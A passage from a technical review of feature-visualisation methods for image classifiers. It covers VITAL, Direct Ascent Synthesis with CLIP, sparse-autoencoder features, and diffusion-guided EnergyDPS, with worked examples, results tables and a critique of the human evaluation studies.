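The loss is the mean squared difference, here (1 + 25 + 1 + 16)/4 = 10.75. Lowering it strengthens two of the eyes and removes the others, whereas activation maximisation would strengthen all four. When several photographs are used, VITAL first averages their sorted lists. It also adds weak penalties on total variation and the size of pixel values.

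Visualising units inside the network requires another correction. Patches that activate an ear unit may also contain grass, and copying their activations would put grass in the picture. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance, an estimate, traced backwards through the layers, of how much it contributed to the target unit. A grass channel with an activation of 8 and a relevance of 0 is reduced to 0.

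Görgün and colleagues checked whether the visualised network and CLIP each classified the network's class images correctly. They included DeepInversion, an earlier method for generating class images that also uses activation statistics but does not work for transformers.

| Images | ResNet50 | CLIP, on images from ResNet50 | ViT-L-16 | CLIP, on images from ViT-L-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olah's recipe | 21.3% | 6.7% | 25.3% | 1.7% |
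| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 44.3% | 3.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | – | – |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 99.8% | 68.2% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – | 64.8% |

MACO's scores are surprisingly low. Fel and colleagues had found that other classifiers correctly labelled 82% to 97% of the images MACO made for ResNetV2, a close relative of ResNet50. The two groups used different settings, including image sizes of 512 pixels in Fel's work and 224 in Görgün's, and the size of VITAL's lead may depend on these settings.

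Much of the clarity of VITAL's pictures for transformers may come from its reference photographs, so the pictures don't establish why earlier ones were diffuse. In the main experiments on classes, the objective doesn't include the class score, so the network affects the result only through the features it extracts from the photographs. If most of the 50 photographs of dumbbells showed an arm, the picture would tend to show one too, whether or not the classifier used arms as evidence. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs from outside the class to the reference set for ResNet50, the share of generated pictures that CLIP labelled correctly fell from 66.6% to 47.3%.

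Relevance reduces this problem for inner units, but the photographs still limit what can appear. VITAL's images are therefore closer to a summary of dataset examples than earlier optimised images were. VITAL's sorted lists also discard position, which probably contributes to its trouble with complicated objects. People found its images of ambulances and vacuum cleaners hard to interpret, and the scorpion and water snake images for one transformer were not clearly recognisable.

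### Generating images from CLIP

VITAL's pictures leave open how much a network could produce without photographs to copy. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, tested this with CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions and never to draw. They build the image from components of many sizes:

I = ½ + ½ tanh( Σ_r resize(P_r) )

where P_r is a component r pixels square, r ranges from 1 to 224, and tanh keeps the result between 0 and 1. They then change all the components at once to bring CLIP's output for the image closer to its output for a text prompt.

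Like Fourier preconditioning, this makes broad patterns grow faster. The two-pixel unit from earlier has a gradient of (2, −1). If the pixels are stored as x₁ = s + u₁ and x₂ = s + u₂, the shared component s has a gradient of 2 − 1 = 1. With a step size of 0.1, s rises by 0.1, u₁ rises by 0.2 and u₂ falls by 0.1, so x₁ rises by 0.3 and x₂ stays the same. The average of the two pixels rises by 0.15, three times as much as with an ordinary step, while the difference between them grows by 0.3 in both cases.

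Fine patterns can therefore still build up, and Fort and Whitaker found they also needed random shifts and noise. At each of 100 steps, they averaged the gradient over 32 altered copies of the image. In most examples they also averaged it over three CLIP models, although one was enough. To keep the words of the prompt from appearing in the picture, they subtracted a second prompt, "Optical Character Recognition".

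The results include recognisable volcanoes, city streets and national flags. Pictures were also reconstructed from CLIP's output alone, which represents an image's 150,528 colour values with 512 numbers. The main objects and the style often survived, but details changed.

Fort and Whitaker conclude that models trained only to discriminate contain rich knowledge of how to generate images. The examples support this well for CLIP. The components contain no information about volcanoes, so the volcano must come from CLIP. The images' natural balance of coarse and fine waves is weaker evidence, because the components favour coarse waves regardless of what the model has learned.

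The paper shows selected examples and does not measure image quality over a large set. Quality varied between runs, and some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason. CLIP also learned from a far wider range of pictures than an ImageNet classifier, which may affect the results as much as the method does. For interpretability, the main limitation is that the images show what the whole model associates with a phrase, not what any unit inside it responds to.

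### Sparse autoencoder features

Even a perfect picture of one unit is confusing if the unit responds to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues had suggested looking at directions in activation space instead but had little idea how to choose them. A sparse autoencoder learns such directions from data. It turns a layer's activations h into a longer list of feature activations z, and then rebuilds h from z. A common training loss is

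‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_k |z_k|

where ĥ is the rebuilt list. The second term penalises active features, so most of them stay at or near zero for any one image.

In the earlier two-unit example, a cat produced activations of (3, 3) and a car (3, 0). An autoencoder with the directions (1, 1) and (1, 0) could describe the cat as three times the first direction and the car as three times the second. The cat and the car then each activate a single, different feature, although both activate the first unit. Activation maximisation works on these features as it does on units.

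Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained an autoencoder on the last layer before the class scores in a ResNet-18 that had been trained to recognise ten kinds of object. A single feature was often strongly associated with a single class. Adjusting random noise to maximise the "golf ball" feature produced first circles and then objects with a golf ball's dimpled surface.

Flovik also tested whether features affect the network's decisions, by editing its final weights:

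w′_ij = w_ij · max(0, 1 − α|c_j|)

Here w_ij is the weight from activation j to class i, c_j is the feature's contribution to that activation, and α is the strength of the edit. If a feature contributes 0.5 to the first activation and nothing to the second, an edit with α = 2 removes the first weight and leaves the second unchanged.

Suppressing the main "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero, with little effect on other classes. A "tower" feature was active for both churches and petrol pumps, but suppressing it lowered accuracy mainly for petrol pumps. Flovik suggests that the model can still recognise churches from other features, such as stained glass.

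These edits are much better evidence than a picture for the claim that a feature matters to a class. They don't test the picture itself, so the "golf ball" image could still include details that have no effect on the feature. It is also not very surprising to find a feature tied to one class in a layer so close to the output. On a set of 100 classes, features were more often shared between classes. Autoencoders trained from different starting points could learn different features, although suppressing a class's main feature had a consistent effect.

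### Weighting natural images by activation

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, questioned whether one best image is the right thing to look for. They propose to explain a feature with a whole distribution of images:

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β s(x))

where x is an image, p(x) its probability among natural images and s(x) the feature's activation. The number β, which is zero or more, sets how much the activation counts, and q(x) is the new probability of the image. The sign ∝ means that one divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to one.

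Suppose there are only four possible pictures, and the feature responds to stripes:

| Picture | p | s | q with β = 1 | q with β = 2 | q with β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty field | 0.90 | 0 | 42.6% | 2.5% | 0.01% |
| Horse with faint stripes | 0.09 | 2 | 31.5% | 13.6% | 0.3% |
| Zebra | 0.01 | 4 | 25.9% | 82.6% | 13.2% |
| Striped noise | 0.000000001 | 10 | 0.001% | 1.3% | 86.5% |

At β = 0, q is the same as p and mostly gives empty fields. At β = 2 it mostly gives zebras. At β = 3 it mostly gives the noise, because the noise's very high activation outweighs the fact that it almost never occurs in nature. Activation maximisation without a regulariser is the extreme case and would always produce the noise. A penalty such as total variation is a crude substitute for p, under which every smooth picture is likely.

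The formula follows from a precise requirement. Among all distributions whose average activation reaches a chosen level, q is the one closest to p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(q‖p) = Σ_x q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) )

The alternative is a hard threshold, which keeps only pictures above a set activation, much as a search for dataset examples does. A threshold of 1.9 leaves horses and zebras in their natural ratio of nine to one, while a threshold of 2.1 removes every horse. With β = 1.2, the formula gives a distribution with the same average activation as the lower threshold, about 2.2, but its divergence from p is 1.5 instead of 2.3. This distribution also changes smoothly as β rises.

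Zhou and colleagues first checked this in a toy experiment with points on a plane, where p is known exactly. They measured each method's total variation distance from p, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1. At an average score of 7, the distance was 0.51 for the soft version and 0.62 for a hard threshold. This supports the mathematics but doesn't show how well anyone can sample real images, for which p is unknown.

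### Guiding a diffusion model by activation

For images, a diffusion model takes the place of p. It starts from noise and removes a little at each step until a picture remains. Zhou and colleagues' sampler, EnergyDPS, adds a push towards higher activation. At step i it does the following:

1. Estimate the finished picture, x̂₀, from the current noisy one, x_i.
2. Take the usual denoising step to get x′_{i−1}.
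3. Run x̂₀ through the vision model and the autoencoder to get the feature's activation, s(x̂₀).
4. Run backpropagation from that activation to x_i, and add the gradient:

x_{i−1} = x′_{i−1} + ζ_i β ∇s(x̂₀)

where ζ_i is a step size. The reason this should work is that log q(x) equals log p(x) + β s(x) plus a constant. Its gradient therefore has two parts, and the diffusion model supplies the first while the feature supplies the second. Each step also adds a little fresh noise, so different runs give different pictures.

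Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on a convolutional version of DINOv3, a vision model that learned without labels, using features from a variant of the sparse autoencoder. They adjusted each method to reach activations close to those of the top four photographs. These are the results for 100 random features:

| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 4.49 |
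| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 6.75 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 0.58 | 6.78 |

QualiCLIP and NRQM rate image quality automatically, and higher scores are better. EnergyDPS scored clearly highest on QualiCLIP but level with DiffExplainer on NRQM, although the paper's text describes EnergyDPS's NRQM score as comparable to MACO's. Neither metric measures whether the picture shows what the feature responds to, so a sharp photograph of the wrong subject could score well.

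DiffExplainer and the similar DEXTER, both from 2025, also use diffusion models but control them through text prompts. As Zhou and colleagues describe them, these methods search for the prompt whose images produce the highest average activation. The prompt can be words or a list of numbers that takes their place. This suits classes, most of which have names, but works less well for a feature that no prompt can describe, such as a particular curve in a particular texture. EnergyDPS avoids this limit because it applies the gradient directly to the image. This account comes from a competitor, and the direct comparison covers only DiffExplainer.

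In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues guided the same sampler with both a feature and CLIP's match to a fixed text prompt. As the match score rose from 4 to 41, the pictures changed greatly, while the feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18. They use this to argue against adding outside objectives. But it also means that very different pictures can activate the feature about equally, and in EnergyDPS the diffusion model strongly influences which of them appear.

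If a feature responds to a curved outline, a diffusion model might complete it as a bird's wing because wings are common in its training data. Generating several samples would help identify the feature, since the outline should recur while the subject varies. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior may favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural ones that affect the vision model. Nguyen's 2016 test, which used classifiers trained on cut-up or recoloured photographs, would also suit this sampler.

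### Human tests of the new methods

Fel and colleagues tested MACO with a version of Zimmermann's task, in which people choose between two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part. In a pilot with Zimmermann's placement of the squares, people with no reference images were right 83% of the time, because one square often covered only background. The researchers therefore moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object. This makes the task a better test of whether people can tell causes from things that just appear alongside them.

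They analysed answers from 174 people on 19 classes in VGG16, ResNet50 and a transformer. MACO images roughly doubled the odds of a right answer compared with no images, and without the transparency they multiplied the odds by 2.5. Doubling the odds would raise a 60% chance of a right answer to 75%. Images from Olah's recipe gave no significant improvement over having none. The transformer was harder to understand than the other two networks. All the units were class outputs, so the result doesn't show that MACO helps with units inside a network.

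Görgün and colleagues later repeated this kind of test with 42 people and ResNet50:

| Images | Correct, four classes | Correct, nine inner units |
|---|---|---|
| Olah's recipe | 90.5% | 87.3% |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | – |
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |

The percentages are consistent with 42 answers per method for the classes and 126 for the inner units. If those counts are right, VITAL beat MACO by three answers on the classes and eight on the inner units. MACO's lead over Olah's recipe was clear in Fel's study, but here it was only one answer on the classes and two on the inner units. The scores were so high that they left little room for differences, and without a comparison group that saw no images, one can't tell how much any of the pictures helped.

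In a larger study, 58 people rated VITAL's images above those of the other methods. In one part, they judged how well an image matched the photographs that most activate a unit, which is close to what VITAL optimises for. In a more demanding part, they described class images in their own words. The median similarity between description and class name, scored automatically, was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL's images. This shows that people can recognise the subject, but not that the network uses everything in the picture.

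Neither group tested dataset examples as a competing kind of explanation. Even if the newer images are better than the old ones, these experiments give no evidence against Borowski and colleagues' finding that photographs help people more than optimised images.

To evaluate EnergyDPS, four people and two AI models rated sets of four images for each of the 100 features, without knowing which method had made them. The people's average scores for how clear the shared idea was, from 1 to 4, were 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 1.92 for MACO. The raters' written descriptions also agreed slightly more for EnergyDPS. But the raters were not asked to predict which new image would activate a feature more, so they could have agreed on a clear but wrong description.
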